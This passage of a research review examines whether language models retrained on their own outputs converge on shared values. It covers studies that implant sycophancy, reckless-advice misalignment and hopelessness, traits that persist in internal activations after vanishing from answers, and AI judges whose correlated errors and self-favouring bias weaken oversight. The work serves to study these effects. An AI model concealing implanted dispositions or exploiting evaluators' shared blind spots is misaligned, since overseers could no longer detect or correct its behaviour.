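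The difference is reliable but small. If every prompt mentioned ten of the families, prompts by different models would share about 6.5 and prompts by the same model about 7.4. Part of the difference may come from prompt length. GPT-5.1 wrote prompts of up to 2,813 words and had the highest overlap, at 0.77. Two prompts that each mention 13 of the 14 families must share at least 12, which gives an overlap of at least 0.86 even if their priorities are quite different. One Claude Sonnet run ended with an eight-word prompt, which has room for only a few families: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Shuffling the labels does not correct for length, because each model tends to write prompts of a characteristic length.

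A more basic problem is that all 54 runs started from the same empty prompt. Runs of one model under one instruction differ only in their random draws, so their agreement cannot show how much of a gap between starting points would close. The three instructions don't supply different starting points either, because each one acted throughout its run, more like an environment.

The instructions affected where the loop ended. When models were asked to improve themselves, 99% of their prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% when they were asked to become happier. Tracking how a model describes its purpose would therefore show different end points for different instructions, even where the words used for values stayed similar.

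Stroganov also asked whether the final values came from the loop or from the model. Five of the models answered three questions about their values without a system prompt and without the loop. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. The paper calls these "base models", but they had all been through the usual training as assistants. The final prompts of every model overlapped more with its own answers than with those of the other models:

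| Model | Extra overlap with its own answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 |
| Grok-4 | 0.03 |

If both directions were equally likely for each model, all five would point this way about one time in 32. The sizes mean little because a model's answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families, so the comparison depends on the one to three that each model left out.

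The timing points to the same conclusion. Clarity, curiosity and honesty were the only values that every model embraced in most of its runs, and they were already in the first prompt the models wrote. Later generations changed the list without replacing this core. They most often added adaptability, safety and care. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt lost at least one of four main families (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier prompt had contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models studied, identified the embraced values for all of them, so some of the agreement between models may come from the evaluator.

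Overall, the evidence favours values that were already present over values that the loop produced, but it does not rule out an attractor. In the theory of iterated learning, a chain returns to the learners' prior, so an attractor of this loop would probably lie close to the values that the model states anyway. But a model given an empty prompt also starts close to those values. In the minimal model, a lineage that starts at m has an expected score of m in every later generation, regardless of the carry-over. In the experiment, the models did not move far from where they began, which would happen with a strong pull, or with no pull and little drift.

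Starting lineages from different prompts would distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could start some with a prompt that tells the model to value flattery and others with one that tells it to value bluntness, then run several lineages from each under the same instruction. If the models removed both preferences, the loop itself would be drawing the lineages together. If they polished the wording but kept the preference, the carry-over would be close to 1. The experimenter would also have to prevent the models from stopping after one generation. Both the prompts and the models' answers to ordinary users would need scoring, since a model can delete a value from its instructions and still act on it.

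## Experiments with models retrained on their own outputs

Among experiments that retrain the model in every generation, two come closest to testing convergence. Guo and colleagues measured the same property in lineages that started from two very different collections of text, but it was a grammatical property that has little to do with a model's values. Roe and colleagues implanted dispositions such as sycophancy and hopelessness, but they scored each lineage only on the trait it had received, so they did not measure the gaps between lineages.

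### Two starting texts and a closing gap

Guo and colleagues tracked compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures, from both starting points. They measured how far apart pairs of sentences were in meaning and in structure, then calculated the rank correlation between the two distances. The correlation is about 0.43 for human writing.

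One set of lineages started with 50,000 natural passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The other started with 50,000 artificial passages from a small grammar, in which every past tense ended in "-ed" and each role in a sentence had a fixed position. With no filter on the text, compositionality developed as follows (averages over five random seeds):

| Generation | LLaMA-2-7B, natural start | LLaMA-2-7B, regular start | Gap | Mistral-7B, natural start | Mistral-7B, regular start | Gap |
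|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA-2, the carry-over is about 0.84 per generation. It was 0.86 over the first three generations and 0.84 over the other seven, so the gap shrank at a nearly constant rate, as the minimal model predicts. But the scores rose and then fell, which a steady pull towards one point cannot produce. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the spread of regular patterns, which are easier to learn. They attribute the fall to the lack of any pressure to communicate, which lets later generations lose the distinctions that the patterns expressed. Whatever caused the rise and fall moved both sets of lineages in the same direction, so its effect largely cancels out of the gap.

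The final gap of 0.02 is imprecise. The five LLaMA-2 lineages with a natural start ended between 0.29 and 0.33. If the others varied as much, the true gap could be anything from zero to about 0.045. Even the top of that range is clearly less than 0.11, so at least most of the gap closed.

The paper is less clear about how the starting text entered the loop. In the published pseudocode, the unmodified base model writes the first generation's text, so the starting text could have influenced the lineages only through the prompts. Elsewhere the paper describes the starting text as the first link in the chain. If the prompts came from the starting text in every generation, the two sets of lineages never had quite the same inputs, yet the gap between them still closed.

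The agreement also appeared while the text was collapsing. In the LLaMA-2 lineages with a natural start, the number of different words fell from 28,412 to 14,209. The effective number of dimensions along which sentences varied fell from 12.4 to 7.2 for meaning and from 9.8 to 4.8 for form. Guo and colleagues show that collapse does not explain the early rise in compositionality, because the variety of meanings had hardly changed by generation 3. But this check does not cover the agreement at generation 10. Two sets of lineages could both score about 0.3 even if they had lost different words and constructions.

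As further evidence of convergence, Guo and colleagues report that the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between random seeds, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Lineages that differ only in their random seeds share a starting point, so this result is weak evidence that different starts lead to the same end. The loss of vocabulary may also explain the drop. Two random samples from one distribution differ by an amount roughly proportional to the number of distinct items in it, so if most of the initial divergence was sampling noise, losing half of the vocabulary would have cut it to about 0.021.

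### Had the lineages arrived?

Guo and colleagues describe generation 10 as an attractor because all five seeds ended in narrow ranges on several measures. But the lineages were still changing. Between generations 7 and 10, compositionality in the LLaMA-2 lineages fell from 0.38 to 0.31, and the share of regular verb forms rose from 0.80 to 0.87, almost as fast as in earlier generations.

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues fit an exponential curve to the size of the change between successive generations. Each change is about 84% as large as the one before, which would complete 95% of the movement by generation 17. In the minimal model, this 84% should equal the share of the gap that carries over, and it does. But if the decline in compositionality kept slowing at this rate, compositionality would fall from 0.31 to about 0.21 before levelling off. Another appendix gives an estimate of 25 to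 30 generations for the same loop, so the rate is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

In the same appendix, lineages trained on 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000 reach their final state by generation 15, about twice as fast. The theory of iterated learning predicts that less data speeds up convergence, but for its Bayesian learners, a tenfold cut would make a gap close about ten times as fast. A prior of fixed weight is therefore a poor approximation of fine-tuning.

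### Selection changed the destination

If the end point belonged to the learner alone, a filter on the training text would not move it. Guo and colleagues ran the LLaMA-2 loop with each of their three filters. To select the best 70%, LLaMA-2-13B scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether its meaning survived a summary. At generation 10, the three versions had these scores:

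| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in translating new sentences into logical form | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Randomly discarding 30% of the text made no detectable difference, so the smaller training set does not explain the effect of selection. The lineages with selection scored higher in compositionality than the unfiltered ones, and the gap grew from 0.02 at generation 3 to 0.07 at generation 5 and 0.17 at generation 10.

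An evaluator from the same family as the learner might give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with Flan-T5-XL, which belongs to a different family from both learners, and compositionality ended at 0.47 instead of 0.48. Flan-T5-XL's scores were only weakly correlated with how closely a passage resembled its own output (r = 0.11, compared with 0.23 for LLaMA-2-13B), which makes a family-specific bias unlikely. However, both evaluators scored text for the same purpose, so we cannot infer from this check where selection for a different purpose would lead.

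The value of 0.48 may not be final either. Compositionality peaked at 0.51 in generation 5 and then declined slowly, and the fitted rate implies that 95% of the movement would take about 33 generations. Guo and colleagues report results from both starting texts only for unfiltered loops. Their experiment therefore shows that an evaluator can change where a lineage ends up, but not whether lineages from both starting texts would then end up in the same place.

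### Implanted traits in restarted loops

Roe and colleagues implanted bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), misalignment (for example, reckless financial advice) and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, in addition to sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy and "lucky". The traits mostly faded or held steady in the restarted question-and-answer loop, where the models advised users on work, health and personal dilemmas.

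Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting model's in generation 4 or later. Amplification was rare and depended on small details. The trait could grow in a "lucky" lineage when implanted with 24 examples, but when it was implanted with 26, its score fell almost to zero by generation 6.

They also tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA in a loop of free-form documents, which resembles training on web text more than training on conversations. Each model continued short neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for pessimism about NVIDIA. Some of these may be due to chance, since one high score in a late generation was enough to count.

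When Roe and colleagues reran question-and-answer cases that had shown growth, they used new random seeds and either kept the starting model or retrained it as well:

| Trait | Growth recurred with the same starting model | Growth recurred with a retrained starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
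| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rows for sycophancy and "lucky" include one case in which growth recurred in five of ten replicas and one in which it recurred in none. Some replicas were likely to show less growth than the original runs, because only runs that grew were replicated and luck helped to select them. At least for hopelessness and sycophancy, the failures in the last column occurred more specifically because retraining with a new seed often failed to implant the trait, so those replicas had little or no starting disposition to lose or amplify. Implanting the trait was very sensitive to the number of training examples. Going from 14 to 16 examples raised a starting model's hopelessness score from above 5 to above 40, and two more took it past 80.

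Hopelessness looks most like a case of two basins. The initial models scored between 2 and 5 on it. In Qwen3-4B, lineages that had received 14, 16 or 20 examples reached scores of 83 to above 99, while those given similar numbers of examples fell back to the initial level. In one case with Llama-3.3-70B, the increase recurred in eight of ten replicas from the same starting model, so chance could decide which way a lineage went, as it would near the border between two basins. But in the upper state, the Llama models repeated apologies ("I'm sorry, I'm sorry") and the Qwen models repeated single words or echoed the question, which is hardly a disposition. Two lineages that reached this state would both score near the top of the scale because both had stopped giving answers.

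Other lineages kept their trait without amplifying it. Bliss held roughly steady when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 new answers, and in longer runs with a strong enough start it persisted for at least 20 generations. If each generation had carried over 90% of the previous one's lead over the initial model, only 12% of the original lead would have been left after 20 generations. Keeping 90% of it for that long requires a carry-over of at least 99.5% per generation. A lineage without the trait would presumably have stayed near the initial model's score, so the gap between the two would have remained.

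### What the base model contributes

The main objection to treating either study as proof of a shared attractor is that the restarts alone could make the lineages converge. Because imitation is imperfect, each restart lets the lineages move back a little towards their common base model, even if training on a model's own output favours no particular behaviour. This would produce both the closing gap that Guo and colleagues found and the fading traits that Roe and colleagues found.

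Guo and colleagues interpret the state at generation 10 as the model's implicit prior over language. On that reading, the loop is supposed to reveal the base model's influence. Whether that influence is a problem depends on what an attractor has to explain. It is a legitimate part of the explanation for where a loop built on LLaMA-2 leads. But the experiment cannot show whether models that have acquired different dispositions would lose them through further self-training, because it restarts from the base model in every generation and so discards the changed weights.

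A return to the base model's own behaviour does not fully explain the results. If the pseudocode is accurate, the base model produced the text of generation 1, which scored 0.43 for compositionality in the lineages with a natural start. Both sets of lineages fell well below that. Returning to the base model's behaviour could still have closed the gap between the two sets while something else lowered all the scores. With a carry-over of 0.84, a loss of 0.035 per generation would lower the score they converge on from 0.43 to 0.21. Sampling is one possible cause of this loss, because compositionality at generation 10 was 0.24 with cautious sampling and 0.37 with freer sampling.

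When Guo and colleagues replaced LLaMA-2 with Mistral-7B, the score ended at 0.34, close to LLaMA-2's 0.31 and 0.33. They take this as a sign that the process does not depend on the architecture. But text from both models scored 0.43 in generation 1, so both would also end at nearly the same score if each loop were pulled towards its base model. A more informative check would use base models that differ clearly on the measured property. The base model can affect how fast a loop changes. Liu and Han found that, under the same replayed sampling noise, restarted loops lost vocabulary variety much faster with the StableLM models than with SmolLM2-1.7B.

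Retrained models can also be slow to return to the base model's behavior. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. Each copy then continued lists of numbers, a filter kept only digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining text, which never mentioned owls. The share of answers to questions about animals that mentioned owls fell from 100% at the start to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, so each generation after the first kept on average about 90% of the previous rate. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. Two of the three lineages were chosen because an unusually large share of their text passed the filter, so other lineages might lose the preference sooner.

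The amount of data does not explain these carry-overs. Bliss barely faded with 250 to 1,000 answers per generation, while the gap in compositionality shrank by about 16% per generation with 50,000 passages. The experiments also differ in their models, learning rates and training methods, so the measured trait is only one possible reason for the different carry-overs. But an experimenter cannot assume that the carry-over for one trait holds for another.

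### Continued loops and preference training

Roe and colleagues obtained their most reliable growth in a continued loop using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each generation, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones.

The experiments with Qwen3-4B covered four traits. Bliss grew strongly, "lucky" grew or held steady in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The bliss and "lucky" scores were still at the initial model's level when the loop began, so a disposition too weak for the evaluator to detect was enough to set the direction of change.

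This looks like the opposite of a shared attractor, but the training procedure itself rewards distance from the initial model. A simplified version of it is

next score = score + g × (score − initial model's score)

where g is a positive number that reflects the strength of the training. Suppose that the initial model scores 20, lineage A scores 40, lineage B scores 25, and g is 0.2. After five generations, A is at about 70 and B at about 32, so the gap has grown from 15 points to 37. In general each generation multiplies the gap by 1 + g, which makes the carry-over greater than 1. The initial model's score acts as a point of repulsion until the lineages approach the end of the scale.

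The "lucky" trait grew even when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back rather than the initial model. Roe and colleagues explain that training keeps strengthening the trait as long as the model writing the rejected answers shows less of it than the model writing the chosen ones. A lineage that has begun to move in one direction therefore keeps moving that way.

Restarting each round of preference training from the initial model mostly removed the growth in "lucky" and misanthropy. Neither rose significantly except when training combined a constant learning rate with a large set of answer pairs, and even then the score stopped rising after the second generation.

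Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training. Their other results suggest that continuing from the previous weights is not enough. They found no amplification when they trained Qwen3-4B on its own documents without restarts. For hopelessness, ordinary fine-tuning produced the same split between lineages that rose sharply and lineages that fell back, with or without restarts. The reliable growth required both continuing from the previous weights and a preference for the newer model's answers.

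The preference runs therefore count against the idea that every form of self-training draws models together, but they provide little evidence about loops without such a preference. The lineages also may not have moved apart in every respect. A "lucky" lineage might also have scored higher on bliss, since both traits involve an effusive tone. In the cases that Roe and colleagues examined more closely, sentences became shorter as the trait grew, and the writing often became repetitive. In the preference runs, average sentence length had fallen sharply by generation 4. Measurements of sentence length could therefore show convergence in the same lineages whose dispositions were moving apart.

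No 2026 study appears to have started continued lineages from opposed dispositions and measured the gap between them. The nearest designs vary how the lineages are trained. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) follows three lineages that began as identical copies of Qwen 2.5 7B and then trained under different rules about how much past data to keep. A test of convergence would need different starts under the same conditions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares a self-trained lineage with one trained on real text. By generation 5, the self-trained lineage's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times its counterpart's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B. These gaps opened because the lineages received different data, so they don't show whether different starting points would matter under the same data.

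In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the OLMo-2 model in a continued loop, each on a billion tokens of its own text per generation. Without prompts, the smaller model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6 over three generations, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 5.4 points to 5.0. Three generations are too few to distinguish slow convergence from parallel decline, and the two models differed in size and ability but did not have opposed dispositions.

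Roe and colleagues' models could provide a first estimate of the unmeasured gap between lineages. Their continued runs cover several traits in the same initial model. If the intermediate models still exist, scoring each of them on every trait would show, without further training, whether a sycophantic lineage and one that expresses hopelessness become more alike.

### Different measures, different answers

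The apparent effect of self-training can depend heavily on what is measured. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) kept training five models on their own outputs for ten generations, using 3,000 texts per generation. Liu claims that surface style features become more common while deep syntax disappears. To test this, Liu chose 17 features of language in advance and ranked them by how many nested grammatical relations they require. Words such as "however" and "perhaps" require none, while passives and questions require two.

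In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" became more than twice as common and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%. The averages for four of the models show a less uniform picture:

| Model | Surface markers | Local syntax | Clause structure | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
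| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

The increase in clause structure for Pythia-1.4B comes mainly from a burst of parentheses; without them, the increase is 12%. But the average also rose in Pythia-410M, and in the largest model the two deepest categories hardly changed. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that surface markers tend to grow more than deeper features do. Across all five models, the rank correlation between a feature's depth and its rate of decline was 0.54. The correlation was significant in every model except GPT-2 (p = 0.14). A comparison run trained on human text showed no such relation.

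Individual features often did not follow a common pattern. Exclamation marks fell by 99% in GPT-2, even though they require no syntax. Question marks also fell in GPT-2 but rose by 44% in Pythia-1.4B. Some general measures moved in the opposite direction from the features they might seem to summarise. In GPT-2, the average depth of the grammatical trees rose by 45% while questions and passives became rarer.

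Liu reports changes relative to each model's own starting rate, so the figures do not show whether the models ended up using any feature equally often. They do show how a measure of disposition could go wrong, because if an evaluator treats hedges as a sign of tact, every lineage may seem to become less blunt even if none has become more willing to agree with its users. In Guo and colleagues' study, rhetorical questions and similar devices had on average lost half of their variety by about generation 3, while basic sentence patterns lasted until about generation 9. Lineages could therefore converge early in their use of rhetorical questions because hardly any were left.

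A trait can also disappear from a model's answers while leaving a trace inside the model. Vo and colleagues compared the internal activations of their owl-loving models with those of the original model along a direction they estimated from the starting models of the other lineages. Mentions of owls kept falling over the ten generations, while the internal measure dropped mainly at the first step and then levelled off.

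When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt used in training, the generation 10 models never mentioned owls, but the internal measure remained positive for every question. Adding the internal change found in one of these models to the original model's activations made the original mention owls, even without the system prompt. An experimenter comparing the answers of an owl lineage and an untreated one would find no gap without the default prompt, but a gap of about 21 percentage points with it.

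## Experiments that expose the effect of shared data, samplers and evaluators

Researchers have varied the sampling noise in a self-training loop while keeping everything else fixed. They have done this less completely for text pools. For evaluators and base models, most of the evidence comes from how often different models make the same mistakes.

### How one seed steers a whole batch

Liu and Han isolated the effect of sampling noise in vLLM. To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary. The draws average 1, and a few are close to zero. The program divides each token's probability by its draw and writes the token with the highest result, so a small draw helps a token and a large one hurts it. A token with probability p and draw x wins with probability

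e^(−x × (1 − p) / p)

Averaged over all possible draws, a token with a probability of 5% wins 5% of the time. But about one draw in 20 is below 0.05, and the token wins 39% of the time with a draw of 0.05 and almost never with a draw of 1.

When every request in a batch uses the same seed, the random draws don't average out across the batch as separate draws would. A word that should appear at some position in 5% of the texts may then appear there in 39% of them or in almost none, whatever the prompts are about. At one early position, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" in 262 of 800 texts, when the word's frequency at other positions implied about five. Each text is still a correct sample from the model, so an experimenter can detect the problem only by comparing texts.

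### Draws that return in every generation

Shared draws do most of their damage when they return after training, because the tokens that won before are now more probable and win by more. Liu and Han separated sharing from repetition with four rules for assigning seeds. They measured what fraction of the four-word sequences in 800 texts were distinct, before training and after three generations:

| Seed rule | Batch shares its draws | Draws return every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
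|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One seed per request, replayed | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| New seed for every request | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when texts in a batch shared the same random draws and those draws recurred. In the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B lineage, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before training, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. The phrase did not appear in any of the prompts or in any text the base model wrote with independent draws. An experimenter who saw only the phrase becoming more frequent might have taken it for an attractor of the model.

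A new shared seed in each generation slowed this growth but did not always stop it. In one StableLM-3B lineage, "British Army Chief General" first appeared in generation 4 and reached 14.5% of the texts by generation 8. In a Minitron-4B lineage, the most common phrase rose from 7% to 30% in one generation.

The shared noise also changed the weights. When Liu and Han sampled the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B model with separate random draws for each request, 46% of the texts still opened with the phrase that had previously filled every text. Using separate draws only for the final measurement would therefore not remove agreement that arose during training.

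Seven of the eight models that Liu and Han tested fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 under the replayed seed. SmolLM2-1.7B, which lost diversity more slowly than the StableLM models, stayed at 0.97. All of these results come from sampling at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, where sampling favours likely tokens more strongly, the two StableLM models lost diversity at about the same slow rate whether the draws were replayed or independent.

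### A phrase that no learner prefers

A shared seed can favour the same words in different models if the models number their tokens the same way. SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-2-1B use the same numbering as StableLM-2-1.6B, and they generated "in" at the position described above in 281 and 268 of 800 texts. StableLM-3B is in the same family as StableLM-2-1.6B but numbers its tokens differently, and it generated "in" there only once.

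Separate loops that replayed the same seed also came to repeat the same phrases. "Car wash" appeared in 67% of Qwen3-1.7B's texts in generation 2 and 93% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's in generation 3. "La County Public" appeared in 35% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts in generation 2 and 71% of SmolLM3-3B's in generation 3. None of the four models wrote these phrases in loops with independent draws.

These percentages come from different generations, and a phrase can disappear as quickly as it appeared. In StableLM-2-1.6B, "La County Public Library" fell from 26% of the texts to under 1% in one generation. Two lineages might therefore share a phrase in one generation and not in another.

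Liu and Han started their lineages from different models, not from opposed dispositions, so we can only infer that a flattering and a blunt lineage that share a base model and a replayed seed would come to repeat phrases that neither learner prefers. If they did, an evaluator might give the two lineages similar scores. It is harder to predict whether shared draws would also close a gap in sycophancy while the text remained readable, because draws favour particular words at particular positions, whereas flattery can take many forms.

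Most conditions consist of a single chain, so the exact figures could change with another seed. The main contrast, between replayed and independent draws, is more secure. A second seed reproduced it in all three models on which Liu and Han tried one, and it was far larger than the variation of up to 0.017 between reruns with the same seed. However, all the models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

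To prevent the collapse, Liu and Han recommend computing each request's seed from the chain's seed, the generation and the request's number. In an experiment with several lineages, each lineage should also have its own chain seed, because two lineages with the same one would still receive the same draws for matching requests. The experimenter can then rerun the lineages with a common chain seed, and any extra convergence in those runs estimates the effect of shared noise.

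### Several models trained on one corpus

Models can also become alike because they learn from the same human text, without any self-training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their random seed. They used five seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured how much two models' predictions of the next token differed. The difference went through four phases:

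| Training steps | Difference between models | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | They give all tokens nearly the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | They learn how common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | They begin to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Slowly falls in larger models | They become better at using long contexts |

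The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had begun. Yet models of every size kept improving at predicting the text throughout training, so during the third phase they were approaching the same target while moving away from each other. Lineages that learn from common text might also diverge for a while, even if training on that text eventually makes them converge.

In the second phase, the models made similar predictions because they had learned word frequencies and ignored the context, so their agreement has little to do with dispositions. By the end of training, they still agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they differed more on rare tokens than they had before training. An average over all tokens can therefore hide disagreement about the words that carry most of a text's meaning.

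Fehlauer and colleagues did not compare these models with others of the same design trained on a different corpus, so the slow reconvergence may come from the text, from the architecture and training method, or from both. To separate these causes, an experimenter could divide a corpus into separate samples and compare models trained on the same sample with models trained on different ones. At least some samples should have different average scores on the measured trait. Otherwise, they may all pull the models in the same direction.

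### Models that learn from each other

Vu and colleagues provide a direct comparison between models with and without a common pool of their own output. One Llama model started with science questions and the other with school mathematics problems, and both also trained on the same text from books. After 15 generations, an encoder measured the similarity of their answers to three kinds of prompt, with 1 as the maximum:

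| Prompts | Start | No pool | Half of the training text from the pool | Only the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The column without a pool shows the effect of the same number of training rounds alone. On science questions, the models became slightly less similar without the pool and much more similar with it. When half of the text came from the pool, their final similarity was 0.18 higher than without it. On books, most of the increase occurred even without the pool, presumably because both models kept training on the same books. If Vu and colleagues had reported only the models with a pool, the rise from 0.50 to 0.64 would have looked like an effect of training on each other's output.

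The similarity in the first two rows reflects shared skills at least as much as shared style, because each model learned the other's task from the pool. At the smaller of two Llama sizes, the science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4 when half of its training text came from the pool, but rose to 2.5 when none did. Two lineages that both learn to answer mathematics problems will give more similar answers to them, even if one still flatters the user and the other is still blunt.

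Sharing a pool of texts can also make models' outputs more alike without any training. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, three models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families each read a random half of the posts and wrote one-sentence forecasts for Bitcoin. One forecast from each model then joined the pool. After 60 rounds, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts, and an overall measure of the distance between the models' average forecasts had fallen from over 20 to about 5.

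At first, the models stressed different things, such as interest rates in one case and new kinds of digital currency in another. Their final forecasts were nearly identical in wording. All three predicted mainstream adoption, institutional integration and a growing user base, and warned of "market volatility and security concerns".

The distance may have fallen partly because each model read more posts as the experiment went on. At the beginning, each read 10 of the 20 posts, so one might happen to get more optimistic posts than another. At the end, each read 100 of 200. Even if the posts had remained equally varied, the average opinion in a random half would have differed only about a third as much between models. A comparison in which each model read the same number of posts as before, but only its own and the original human ones, would show how much of the agreement comes from reading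 each other's posts. Since the weights stayed fixed, the experiment also does not show whether the models would remain alike once they stopped reading from the pool.

For self-training, the matching control gives each lineage its own pool while keeping the amount of training text and the share of human text the same. The human text may also be a shared input, as the results for books suggest, so a further set of lineages needs separate human text too.

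### How much a second evaluator adds

An experimenter who suspects the evaluator can score the texts again with another one. But if both evaluators make the same mistakes, they may both report a convergence that never happened. Suppose that n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors. Together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. By this formula, two judges count as two if r is 0 and as one if r is 1.

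Two studies from 2026 provide recent values of r. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The last column applies the formula to a pair of judges with the average correlation:

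| Two judges from this group | Average error correlation | Independent judges that the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier and one small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| Ten judges built from five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 1.66 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.43 |
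| Frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.28 |

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. With an average correlation of 0.39, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since an "error" means disagreeing with a majority that could be narrow. But Kohli found that how much people disagreed on each item explained only a small part of the judges' shared failures.

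Voting across models does not remove their shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Judges may give similar scores because they are accurate or because they share errors. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. To find out whether the judges share errors, an experimenter needs labels that do not come from them.

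### Why a different family may not be enough

A second evaluator from a different model family may not share fewer errors with the first. Before collecting their data, Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors than judges from different families. This held on one dataset, but on another, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer. Among frontier models, errors were about as correlated within one company as between companies.

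*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger comparison, points in a similar direction. It analysed the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random choice. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points on the first and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers. Replacing an evaluator with a better one from another company may therefore leave many of its errors in place.

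Judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine judges marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). For every judge, greater similarity was associated with higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

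In a self-training loop, an evaluator with this bias might draw the lineages towards its own writing style. Goel and colleagues tested scores for correctness, not dispositions, so we don't know how strong this effect would be for a trait such as sycophancy.

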